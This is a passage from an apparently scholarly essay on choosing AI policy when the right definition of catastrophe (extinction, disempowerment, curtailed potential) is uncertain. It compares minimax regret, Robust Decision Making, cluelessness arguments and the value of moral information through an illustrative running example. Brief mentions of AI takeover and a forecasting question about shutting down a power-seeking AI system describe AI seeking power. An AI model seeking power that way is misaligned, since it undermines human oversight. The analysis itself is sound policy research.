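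The result can also depend on whether people consider projects together. One of Anderson and Zachary's examples has two identical projects. Doing either one leads to a regret of 3 in the first scenario, and skipping it leads to a regret of 4 in the second. Someone who considers them separately will approve both, since 3 is less than 4. When the projects are considered together, the largest regret is 8 for doing neither, 6 for doing both and 4 for doing just one, so the rule recommends doing one.

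### Changing the definitions and their scale

An adviser who uses minimax regret still has to decide which definitions to include, and this can matter as much as choosing credences. Dropping the extinction definition changes no option's largest regret, even though that definition had the highest credence in the earlier calculation. If the adviser drops the curtailed-potential definition instead, the Central project wins with a largest regret of only 1. As long as that definition is included, the result is the same whether the adviser's credence in it is 30% or 0.3%. Doss-Gollin (2026), in *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty*, makes a similar point about engineering, where methods presented as avoiding probabilities often bring them back through the choice of scenarios.

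The rule also needs a common scale, since it compares a regret of 8 under one definition with a regret of 10 under another. Manski's applications to medicine and climate policy have one already, because a single welfare measure covers every case. With three definitions of catastrophe, the adviser has to supply it. If avoiding curtailed potential again matters *s* times as much as avoiding the other catastrophes, the largest regrets are

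- Central project: 10*s*, or 1 if that is larger
- Transparency work: 8, or 2*s* if that is larger
- Open release: 11, whatever *s* is.

The Central project ranks first if *s* is below 0.8, Transparency work if it is between 0.8 and 5.5, and Open release if it is above 5.5. Transparency work ranks first over a wider range than under expected choiceworthiness, where the range was 1.5 to 3.5. But under minimax regret, a low credence cannot offset high stakes. If *s* is 1,000, Open release ranks first even if the adviser is almost certain that the curtailed-potential definition is wrong, so minimax regret is more exposed to fanaticism than expected choiceworthiness.

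*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical methods for choosing policies, finds it difficult to give regret a concrete meaning, but suggests that the largest regret could be interpreted as the most compensation a policymaker might have to pay. That makes sense for a tax or a training scheme, but it doesn't provide a scale for extinction, because no payment could compensate people for it.

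### A winner that does almost nothing

If Transparency work were only a tenth as effective as the adviser thought, with gains of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 points, its largest regret would rise to 9.8. It would still rank first, because the largest regret is 10 for both the Central project and no action. It would rank first even with a hundredth of the original gains, because it would still be slightly better than doing nothing.

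No set of credences could justify this choice by expected value either. If the credence in the curtailed-potential definition is high enough for the weakened Transparency work to beat the Central project, it is also high enough for Open release to beat them both. Anderson and Zachary give an abstract example in which the rule also chooses an option that is not best under any probabilities.

Critics of minimax regret see such results as a sign of extreme aversion to ambiguity. The rule gives up large gains under some definitions to avoid one large regret, even if the definition that produces that regret is very unlikely to be right. In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) object that related worst-case rules give the most extreme views too much power. The paper is about robust decision-making, a method of policy analysis that often measures performance by regret.

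A defender can reply that calling a definition unlikely assumes a credence, and the rule is for people who have none. This is fair if they really have none, but most advisers could at least give each definition a minimum credence. Anderson and Zachary describe a version of the rule that uses this partial information. The adviser considers every set of credences that meets the minimum, finds each option's highest expected regret across those sets, and chooses the option for which it is lowest. In the running example, a minimum of 3% for each definition is enough to rank the Central project above the weakened Transparency work. Ranking it above the original Transparency work takes a minimum of about 22%.

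Manski recommends diversifying to guard against a large mistake. When a planner can give different treatments to different people, the minimax-regret choice is usually a mixture, which leads to both kinds of error but limits the size of each. In the running example, the best mixture is 37.5% Central project and 62.5% Transparency work, which cuts the largest regret from 8 to 5. Because the Central project can't be divided, the mixture would have to be a lottery.

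Savage was cautious about the rule, but it seemed acceptable to Savage when the smallest achievable regret was much lower than what people might suffer under other serious options, so that nobody had much to complain about. The running example doesn't meet this condition, since 8 is not much lower than 10, 11 or 13. By 1971, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

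The revised Central project, with strong outside checks, could change that. Its gains are +3, +9 and +1, and its regrets are 2, 1 and 3. Supporters of each definition would give up at most 3 points, which is less than half the largest regret for Transparency work.

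## Looking for options that hold up under every definition

The version of the Central project with strong outside checks beats no action under all three definitions, though it isn't the best option under any of them. An adviser could look for options like this from the start by testing each proposal against many assumptions and changing it wherever it fails. People who plan for droughts and floods already work this way.

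### Testing plans until they fail

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe *Robust Decision Making* (RDM), a method from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It suits what they call deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are. Analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best plan. In RDM they start with a plan and search for the futures in which it would fail. There are four steps:

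1. Decision-makers set out their goals, options and uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and record how each plan performs.
3. They use statistics to find what the failures have in common.
4. Decision-makers weigh the trade-offs, then either settle on a plan or revise it and test again.

In 2005 a water agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 it cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. These failures occurred when less rain fell, less of that rain reached underground reserves, and climate change had unexpectedly large effects on imported water, all at the same time. RAND then tried a version with the same first steps, in which the agency would compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too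 large. That version failed in only about 30 cases. The agency chose it and added some recycling and water storage, which reduced the failures to 25.

Another study shows how one assumption can determine whether a policy appears to save or cost money. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it later did. Two government agencies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee saved money at almost any other level of compensation.

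### Adding definitions to the test

An adviser using RDM can treat the definition of catastrophe as one more assumption to vary. RDM studies mostly vary facts, such as rainfall, but Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes RDM as a method for many objectives as well as many scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad also quote an early RAND account, according to which a robust strategy should do well under "different value measures".

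Let *k* be the number of percentage points by which the original Central project raises the probability of a closed human regime, which is 16 in the running example. Its gain under the curtailed-potential definition is then 10 − *k*. Suppose the credences in the other two definitions stay in their original 4-to-3 proportion. The project then does more harm than good, on average, if the credence in the curtailed-potential definition is above these levels:

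| Added probability of a closed regime (*k*) | Credence above which the project does harm |
|---:|---:|
| 10 points or less | Never |
| 12 points | 77% |
| 16 points | 52% |
| 20 points | 40% |

As with the water plan, failure requires a combination of conditions. The table also shows that using outside checks to keep *k* below the 10-point break-even would prevent the failure at any credence.

An adviser who can't choose credences can test all of them. Every set of three credences is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty in one definition. The Central project does harm in a region at the curtailed-potential corner. This region extends 60% of the way along one edge and 37.5% along the other, so it covers 0.6 × 0.375 = 22.5% of the triangle. The project is better than no action in the remaining 77.5%.

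The next table gives the same kind of figure for each option, plus the share of credences on which it is the best of the original five and the shares on which it gains at least 1 or 2 points. The underlying numbers are again illustrative.

| Option | Best option | Better than no action | Gains at least 1 point | Gains at least 2 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transparency work | 17% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
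| Central project | 57% | 78% | 69% | 60% |
| Open release | 16% | 53% | 30% | 13% |
| Deals with AIs | 10% | 45% | 29% | 16% |

### Why settle for good enough?

Choosing by the first column follows the *domain criterion*, which Martin Starr proposed in 1966. It favours the option that is best on the most sets of probabilities, which here is the Central project. Choosing by one of the other columns is *robust satisficing*, which favours the option that is good enough on the most sets. Transparency work wins if any gain counts as good enough, or if the threshold is 1 point. The Central project wins if the threshold is above about 1.6 points.

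Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should settle for good enough. Writers on RDM often cite the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people with limited time should stop searching once they find a satisfactory option. Mogensen and Thorstad think this argument fits poorly, because robust satisficing compares options that have already been identified. The method can't be justified by its track record either, because it is new and the policies it recommends take decades to play out.

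They find a better argument in voting theory. If we treat each set of probabilities as a voter, the domain criterion is like an ordinary election, in which everyone votes for one favourite. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. Ordinary elections can go wrong when similar candidates split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that mixes taxes and subsidies, and 40% prefer taxes alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the mixed policy, each may get 30%, and taxes alone will win.

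The same thing could happen to the Central project. If someone proposed four nearly identical versions that split its 57% equally, each would be best on about 14% of credences, and Transparency work would win with 17%. Under approval voting, a voter who accepts one version can accept them all. This matters for policy because anyone can split a proposal into as many versions as they like.

The argument works only if the standard for "good enough" stays the same when options are added or removed. RDM studies usually define "good enough" as having a small regret, and an option's regret depends on the other options. Suppose a regret of up to 8 points is acceptable. Transparency work then passes under all three definitions and the Central project under two. Adding the earlier proposal for one government to seize all advanced AI raises Transparency work's regret under the disempowerment definition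 to 13, so it too passes under only two.

RAND's researchers defend regret by arguing that decision-makers don't want their choices to look foolish later. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to the problem of irrelevant options. They also argue that catastrophe is an absolute standard. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

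One danger of accepting anything good enough is choosing an option that another beats in every case. If any gain counts as good enough, Transparency work at a tenth of its strength passes on 100% of credences, just like the full-strength version. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest using robustness only as a first filter and ruling out such options separately. They think a bigger obstacle is that approval voting may be better than ordinary voting but still worse than some third method that needs no threshold.

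Another problem is that counting credences is meant for people who don't have credences, but it can give them some. To say that the Central project does well on 78% of credences, an adviser has to decide how much each part of the triangle counts. If the parts count equally and the 78% is a probability, the adviser's average credence in each definition is one-third. Someone with those credences could instead calculate expected choiceworthiness, which is 2.7 for the Central project and 1.7 for Transparency work.

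A possible reply from Mogensen and Thorstad is that if no single set of credences is correct, the share of sets on which an option does well isn't the probability of anything. They are unsure whether this will persuade people. It also doesn't work for a study that counts possible futures, because exactly one of those will happen.

The percentages also depend on how the adviser lists the definitions. Splitting the extinction definition into two versions with the same gains raises the Central project's share from 77.5% to 86.5%. Transparency work stays at 100% however the adviser lists them, because it is better than no action under each definition and therefore under every mixture of them.

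### A fourth definition

Adding definitions can still change which options are robust. Suppose the adviser adds one under which extinction is acceptable, but permanent AI rule and a closed human regime are not. Someone might hold this view if they see no loss in future people never existing but think living under permanent domination is terrible. The second column below gives the gains under this definition. The last two columns give the share of all possible credences under which each option is better than no action.

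| Option | Gain under the fourth definition | Share with three definitions | Share with four definitions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transparency work | +1 | 100% | 100% |
| Open release | +6 | 53% | 86% |
| Central project | −10 | 78% | 44% |
| Deals with AIs | −7 | 45% | 19% |

Open release and the Central project have swapped places in the ranking, although no forecast has changed. The revised Central project passed under the first three definitions but loses 2 points under the fourth.

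Transparency work passes this test but would fail under some other definitions. A person who fears that a free, expanding civilisation would spread suffering through space might count the open future as the catastrophe and accept the other three. Transparency work makes the open future more likely, so it would lose 2 points. With enough unusual definitions, an adviser could disqualify any option. It is reasonable to test only the definitions that the adviser, or the people the policy affects, take seriously, but choosing them requires a judgement about which definitions are plausible.

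Transparency work is also vulnerable to small forecasting errors. Suppose disclosure helped careless developers catch up, making extinction 1.5 percentage points more likely than the adviser forecast and the open future 1.5 points less likely. The gains would fall to −0.5, +0.5 and +0.5, and transparency work would beat no action on only 75% of credences. The Central project's 10-point gain under the disempowerment definition would stay positive after a much larger error.

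### When no single set of credences is defensible

Testing every credence treats near-certainty in an odd definition the same as a moderate view. Many philosophers prefer *imprecise credences*, which include only the probabilities that a person's evidence and arguments don't rule out. *A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone whose credence that an AI pause would reduce existential risk is the whole range from 0.45 to 0.65. This person doesn't think any number in the range is more likely to be right than another.

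Suppose the adviser's credence in the curtailed-potential definition is anywhere from 20% to 50%, with credences in the other two still in a 4-to-3 ratio. The Central project's expected gain falls from 4.1 points at 20% to 0.3 at 50%, while that of Transparency work stays between 1.5 and 1.7. Transparency work beats the other three original options throughout the range, so only it and the Central project remain in contention.

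Philosophers disagree about how to choose between Transparency work and the Central project. Under the *maximality rule*, one option is preferable to another only if it has the higher expected value on every admissible set of credences. Neither option does, so the adviser may choose either. A rule that compares the lowest expected values favours Transparency work. A rule that averages the lowest and highest values favours the Central project, by 2.2 to 1.6.

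The forecasts may be imprecise too. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about an act's distant effects. In the first, people have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, and can reasonably ignore those effects. In the second, which she called complex cluelessness, they have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh those reasons. Major AI policies seem to belong to the second group, since people can name several ways each might prevent or cause a disaster.

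Anthony DiGiovanni has developed the most far-reaching version of this worry in a series of posts that began in 2025. It rests on *unawareness*, which means that people have never thought of some possible outcomes and can describe others only vaguely. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for its total effects on everyone, people must in some sense expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
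2. If their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no basis for that expectation.
3. Because of unawareness, their understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions.

Impartial concern for total consequences therefore never justifies preferring one action to another. DiGiovanni holds that people can still have other kinds of reasons, such as honesty and compassion.

According to DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, people do not know precisely how good broad outcomes such as an AI takeover are, or how well a given intervention steers towards or away from them. DiGiovanni proposes a form of expected value that takes unawareness into account, and argues that it does not allow interventions to be compared. In the running example, suppose each gain from Transparency work could be 3 points higher or lower than the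 adviser's figure. Under every definition, some admissible forecasts would then make this work worse than doing nothing, so the maximality rule would no longer favour it.

DiGiovanni argues against assuming that unknown effects cancel out, because not knowing whether they are good or bad is no reason to think they balance exactly, and discovering a single new effect would upset the balance. *Axiological Cluelessness*, by contrast, argues that people who know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad should give each possibility a probability of 50%. The distant future's expected value is then zero, so preventing extinction is valuable only because it saves the lives of people alive today.

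The preprint applies this to an earlier estimate for a $250 billion programme to reduce the risk of extinction from disease. The number of life-years at stake falls from 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹¹, and under all but one of the estimates a life-year costs more to save than the $100 it costs through leading health charities. But if the probability of a good future is 50.1% instead of 50%, the programme beats the charities on four of the six estimates. DiGiovanni's case against precise numbers looks strong here, because few people could defend a probability about the distant future to a tenth of a percentage point, and anyone whose range is 45% to 55% would get both results.

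### Replies to the unawareness argument

From 17 to 23 August, EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) collected responses to DiGiovanni. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the related competition drew 76 essays. The judges, DiGiovanni and the researchers Jesse Clifton and Andreas Mogensen, saw promise in the winning entries, but no judge significantly changed their mind.

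Thornley (2026) won first prize for *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*. Thornley imagines someone who has no idea whether a certain claim is true. They can save 100 people if it is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither gamble beats the certain option under every admissible probability, so DiGiovanni's first premise gives no reason to prefer either gamble to it. Yet saving one person is not the best choice under any probability. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles would save 50 people on average, whatever the probability, so it seems justified to prefer at least one of the gambles to the certain option.

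This result applies to the weakened Transparency work, which gains 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 points under the three definitions and is not the best option at any credence. A lottery with a 36% chance of the Central project and a 64% chance of Open release gains about 0.2, 3.0 and 0.4 points. It beats both the weakened Transparency work and no action under every definition, even though each project in it is harmful under at least one. Governments would object to this lottery as they would to any other, but it shows that holding up under every definition can be a very low standard.

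Thornley recommends choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one admissible probability. This advice is harder to follow because, as Thornley accepted in the comments, a proposed shortcut for ruling out other options does not work. Clifton objected that being best under one probability is weak support for an option. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one forecast and terrible under another that favours leaving to campaign for a pause. Open release has the same problem, since it is best under 16% of credences and worse than doing nothing under 47%.

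Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, criticises the maximality rule. If an action's expected value ranges from a tiny loss to a gain of a million, the rule does not rank it against doing nothing. Yet a tiny piece of evidence that ruled out the loss would produce a full preference for the action. Vinding would let preferences come in degrees. One formula divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. A result of 1 or more means the ranges do not overlap. For the adviser with the 20% to 50% range, the Central project scores about 0.28 against Transparency work, which is a weak preference.

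DiGiovanni partly sympathizes with the criticism of maximality but thinks the vagueness returns, because people often can't say even roughly where the ranges start and end. Clifton pointed out that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse the preference under this formula. Another entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland*, starts with an easy case, a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, and adds uncertainty step by step. It asks when a justified preference becomes arbitrary, and whether this always happens before we reach a real decision.

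DiGiovanni's argument also challenges robust satisficing. DiGiovanni says that even if a rule of thumb favours an action, we still need a reason to believe that the rule tracks good consequences. An adviser may have no such reason for consequences across the whole future, but they may have other grounds for acting. For example, the public arguably has a right to know what powerful AI systems can do, which would support Transparency work even if its distant effects were impossible to judge.

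### Robust strategies for AI

Some recent proposals for AI aim at similar robustness. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and to develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled military capabilities. The strategy is meant to avoid strategic disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. It also aims to leave decision-makers as many long-term options as possible.

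That makes Rideout attractive to people who disagree about who will reach AGI first, or when. Whether it holds up under different definitions of catastrophe is a separate question. Deterring a war that might kill everyone is a gain under all three of the original definitions, but new military AI could also help a government entrench itself, or give AI systems control over weapons that people cannot properly supervise. If those effects were large enough, the strategy could hold up under every forecast of the race but still do net good under one definition and net harm under another.

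Other RAND researchers also recommend resilience. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines it with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues that countries compete over the long run for the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so good risk management could be a competitive advantage. If so, even people who mainly want their country to win have a reason to support risk management.

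A policy can help under every definition and still reduce the risk only slightly. In the running example, Transparency work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9% under the extinction definition, from 30% to 28% under the disempowerment definition and from 40% to 38% under the curtailed-potential definition. Those reductions are worth having, especially if the work is cheap and doesn't interfere with anything else. But choosing it instead of the Central project would mean giving up a further 8-point reduction under the disempowerment definition.

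The revised Central project comes closer to being both robust and strong. It lowers the same three risks to 7%, 21% and 39%, and gains at least 2 points for 94% of possible credences in the original definitions. It does worst under the curtailed-potential definition, where it gains only 1 point and depends on outside checks that work. If the project raised the probability of a closed regime by 10 points instead of 8, it would again be worse than doing nothing under that definition. Combining it with Transparency work would gain 4, 11 and 3 points if the effects added up, but they would probably overlap, since outsiders can't check a project that discloses nothing.

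## What it is worth to settle the definition before acting

A robust option lets an adviser act without knowing which definition of catastrophe is right. The adviser could instead try to learn more about the definitions before choosing an intervention. Decision theory has a standard way to calculate how much that would be worth.

### The value of a perfect answer

MacAskill and colleagues explain the method with an ice-cream seller who can rent a beach stall for $10. The seller will make $50 before rent on a sunny day and nothing on a rainy one, and thinks the two are equally likely. Renting is worth $15 on average, so without a forecast the seller should rent. With a perfect forecast, the seller would rent only on sunny days and make $20 on average, so the forecast is worth up to $5. It would be worth nothing to someone who could sell 40 ice creams in the rain, because that person would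 rent the stall whatever the forecast.

The same calculation works for definitions. Let m₁, m₂ and m₃ be the highest gain that any option offers under each definition, and let M be the highest expected choiceworthiness available now. The value of perfect information is

c₁ × m₁ + c₂ × m₂ + c₃ × m₃ − M.

In the running example, the three definitions have credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. An adviser who chooses now picks the Central project, which has an expected gain of 2.8. An adviser who knew the right definition would pick Deals with AIs under the first definition (a gain of 5), the Central project under the second (10) or Open release under the third (4). The average gain would be 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2, so learning the right definition before choosing is worth 6.2 − 2.8 = 3.4. Gains are in percentage points of the chance of avoiding whatever the right definition counts as a catastrophe,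 and all the numbers are illustrative.

Doss-Gollin describes regret and the value of information as two views of the same gap. The Central project's regrets are 1, 0 and 10 points, and their credence-weighted average is 3.4, the same as the value of a perfect answer. A better option can reduce this average regret and so make research less valuable. If the adviser can choose the revised Central project, which has strong outside checks, the best score without research rises to 4.2 and the value of a perfect answer falls to 2.0.

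### Which question to ask

Research might answer only a yes-or-no question about one definition. The table shows which of the original five options the adviser would choose after each answer.

| Is this definition right? | Choice if yes | Choice if no | Average score | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Curtailed potential | Open release | Central project | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| Disempowerment | Central project | Deals with AIs | 4.4 | 1.6 |
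| Extinction | Deals with AIs | Central project or Transparency work | 3.2 | 0.4 |

Information has value only if it could change the choice. If the adviser learns that the curtailed-potential definition is right, they switch from the Central project, which would lose 6 points, to one that gains 4. This 10-point improvement has a 30% chance of happening, so settling the definition is worth an expected 3.0 points. If the definition turns out to be wrong, the Central project stays in first place and the information adds nothing.

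Settling whether the disempowerment definition is correct would change the adviser's choice only if the answer were "no". The Central project's score would then fall to −0.3, and the adviser would switch to Deals with AIs, which would score 2.0. Settling the extinction question is worth little because, after a "yes", the adviser would switch from the Central project to an option only 1 point better.

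These values have little to do with how much the adviser would learn. *Entropy* is a standard measure of uncertainty, which is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Asking about extinction is worth the least, even though it would remove about 62% of the entropy in the adviser's credences, compared with about 56% for each of the other questions.

Learning how much is at stake can also be valuable. Suppose the adviser thinks the exchange rate *s* for the curtailed-potential definition is equally likely to be 1 or 5. Transparency work then ranks first, with a score of 2.8. If the adviser knew *s*, they would choose the Central project at 1 and Open release at 5, for an average score of 3.85. Knowing *s* is therefore worth about 1.1 points.

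Higher stakes don't always make it more valuable to know the right definition. Once *s* is above 3.5, the adviser already chooses Open release, and learning the definition helps only if curtailed potential turns out to be the wrong one. The value of a perfect answer then stays at 6.1 points, even if *s* is 1,000.

### When the answer may be wrong

Moral research doesn't produce certainty, so the adviser needs a formula for partial information. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities of a study's possible results, and M₁, M₂ and so on the highest expected choiceworthiness after each result. The study is worth

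p₁ × M₁ + p₂ × M₂ + … − M.

The adviser uses Bayes' rule to calculate how each result should change the credences. Suppose a study tests whether the curtailed-potential definition is right, and is equally reliable whether the definition is right or wrong.

| Reliability | Credence after a "yes" | Choice after a "yes" | Value of the study |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 100% | 100% | Open release | 3.0 |
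| 90% | 79% | Open release | 2.1 |
| 75% | 56% | Transparency work | 0.9 |
| 60% | 39% | Central project or Transparency work | 0 |

If the study is 75% reliable, a "yes" leads the adviser to choose Transparency work, which is not the best option under any single definition. At 60% reliability, the study could raise the adviser's credence from 30% to 39%, but no result would make another option better than the Central project.

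MacAskill and colleagues consider a similar case in which the leader of a foundation can spend $10 million on malaria nets or on a campaign to get hens out of cages. Every $100 provides one year of healthy human life if spent on nets, or frees 3,800 hens if spent on the campaign. The leader is 99% sure that the hens' conditions have no moral value, and has a 1% credence that improving them for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. Given those beliefs, the expected value of spending the $10 million is 100,000 healthy years for the nets and 38,000 for the campaign.

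If the leader learned that the hens do matter, the campaign would be worth 3.8 million healthy years. A perfect answer is therefore worth 1% of the 3.7-million-year difference, or 37,000 years, and the leader should pay up to $3.7 million for it. If the majority opinion of philosophers is right 90% of the time, learning it is worth about $2.3 million. At 75% reliability it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because the leader would buy nets whatever the philosophers thought.

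MacAskill and colleagues chose realistic costs but invented the credences. Their result also depends on a common scale for hens and people, and all of the information's value comes from a very unlikely view. They conclude more generally that moral information can sometimes be worth a large share of a budget, whereas foundations spend almost nothing on it. They estimate that the world probably spends less than 0.05% of its income on working out what people ought to do. One reason to spend more is that an adviser who settles on a definition of catastrophe can apply it to every later policy.

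### What could count as evidence about a definition

MacAskill and colleagues define moral information as anything, such as an argument, an experience or an intuition, that should change a person's beliefs about a fundamental moral claim. For example, an argument that nobody loses anything if future generations never exist would weaken one reason for treating lost potential as a catastrophe, but it would not change how bad a dictatorship is for the people living under it.

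Conceptual analysis can change a ranking without changing any credence. Suppose analysis convinced the adviser that the reasons for the disempowerment definition apply equally to people living under a permanent human dictatorship. The closed human regime would then score 0 under that definition, so the disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions would agree about every future in the running example. With the same credences, the Central project would fall from first place to last, with a score of −2.0, and Transparency work and Open release would tie for first with 1.6.

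Surveys show what people value, which matters for choosing a definition of catastrophe only if those values are evidence of what is right or give people a claim to decide. An official acting for the public has more reason to follow a survey than a philosopher who thinks the majority may be mistaken. People's views about extinction seem unstable, so their answers after discussion would probably be better evidence than their first reactions.

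AI might speed up moral inquiry. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests AI-assisted reflection, or AI with a superhuman ability to produce new ethical arguments, as ways to find better values before any lock-in. But people may struggle to check arguments beyond their own ability, and training could bias a system toward its developer's conclusions. This is a particular concern here because the definitions disagree about whether permanent AI rule is acceptable.

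The adviser has to estimate the reliability of any source. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people check how many months of study it took them to change their minds, how often they did so and how much it affected their later decisions. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objects that frequent changes of mind may reflect overconfidence rather than learning. MacAskill and colleagues accept that people probably overreact to new moral arguments, but reply that self-interest, conformity and attachment to the status quo also make them too slow to change their views.

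### Would a moral parliament pay for research?

Moral information is harder to value if the adviser uses bargaining, because delegates may oppose research that would lose them seats. Plant imagines a philanthropist with 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another, who expects to reach 50% in each after studying more philosophy. Plant is not sure whether the side that would lose seats would block the study, or whether the other side would use its own share of the philanthropist's time to carry it out.

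Part of the puzzle comes from how Plant sets up the case. Someone who expects study to raise a credence from 40% to 50%, on average, already has a reason to raise it now. If the philanthropist's credences are consistent, the philanthropist can't expect study to gain seats for either side, on average.

The delegates see things differently, because each is certain of one definition. Suppose the adviser's parliament of 100 considers the 90% reliable study of the curtailed-potential definition. The curtailed-potential delegates are sure that definition is correct, so they expect their 30 seats to become about 72 on average. The others are sure it is wrong, so the extinction delegates expect to go from 40 seats to 50, and the disempowerment delegates from 30 to 38. All of them would vote for the study, even though their expectations add up to 160 seats.

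But a unanimous vote doesn't tell the adviser how much to pay for the study, and it depends on the delegates being certain, which the adviser is not. Plant proposes adding undecided delegates, who would be as unsure as the adviser. To value the study, however, they would have to average its gains across the definitions. That requires a common scale, which bargaining is supposed to make unnecessary.

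### What forecasts can teach

Researchers have measured the value of information for AI forecasts, though with a different metric. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for earlier events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with excellent forecasting records). Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. A *conditional tree* is a diagram that links such events to the outcome and shows how each would change the outcome's probability.

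The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions and put a shortlist to eight superforecasters and 11 experts. If a person's forecast of extinction moves from *u* to *v*, the size of the change is

D = v × log(v / u) + (1 − v) × log((1 − v) / (1 − u)).

A question's value is the average of D over a "yes" and a "no", weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. McCaslin and colleagues report it as a percentage of what the person would gain from learning for certain whether extinction happens. These were some of the average scores:

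| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response barely reduces the risk | 6.3% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system because it seeks power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, investment in AI is high and signs of safety are poor | 0.5% | 10.2% |
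| By 2070, no AGI exists that does well on tests of alignment | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters, who put the chance of extinction at 0.25% on average, would learn most from concrete harm. The experts put it at 17% and would learn most from progress on alignment or the lack of it. For events by 2030, questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting websites.

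The samples were small, so one person could strongly affect a score. The question about AI systems keeping people from voting or travelling scored 3.6%, mostly because of one superforecaster whose own score for it was 25%. That person thought the event only 0.5% likely, but their estimated probability of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

These percentages measure how much uncertainty an answer would remove, not whether it would lead anyone to a better decision. The running example's extinction question shows how much the two can differ. The percentages also depend on the choice of extinction as the final outcome. For someone who accepts the disempowerment definition, AI systems that keep people from voting are a step towards the catastrophe itself, so a tree built for that definition might rank the questions differently.

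A forecast can affect the sign of an option's value and still not be worth improving. In the running example, three forecasters disagreed about the Central project's sign under the curtailed-potential definition because they expected it to raise the probability of a closed human regime by 8, 12 or 16 percentage points. But at the adviser's credences, the project ranks first in all three cases, so finding out which forecaster is right is worth nothing. If the increase were equally likely to be 12 or 28 points, finding out which would be worth 1.2, because the adviser would switch to Transparency work at 28.

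### Evidence that never settles the matter

People can study the same evidence for weeks and hardly change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project with 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% in the worried group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical group. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well. One of the best questions they found will have an answer by 2030, but they expected that answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

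The groups were much closer on a broader question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about several severe outcomes over the next thousand years, including very low wellbeing and large falls in population, the median forecast was 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. Some of their apparently deep disagreement about AI therefore depended on which outcome and period the question covered.

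People can at least check disputed forecasts against what happens, although the results may not favour either side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI.

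Nobody will ever be able to score a definition of catastrophe in this way. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, also doubt that people will come to agree on what makes the future good. If there is a moral truth, it may be too alien to motivate them, and if there isn't, people who start with different values will probably still differ in the end.

Lasting disagreement among researchers is also evidence about how reliable their conclusions are. If equally careful researchers split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, so the conclusion of one picked at random is 50% reliable. In the running example, that is too low, because a study must be more than 60% reliable to be worth anything. An adviser may still learn from the researchers' arguments, but needs a reason to think they can judge those arguments better than the researchers did.

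### Research with a preferred answer

People who pay for research often want a particular result. Suppose supporters of the Central project fund a study of the curtailed-potential definition. The study always gives a "no" if the definition is wrong, but it also gives a "no" half the time if the definition is right. An adviser who knows about this bias can ignore a "no" and act on a "yes", so the study is worth 1.5 points.

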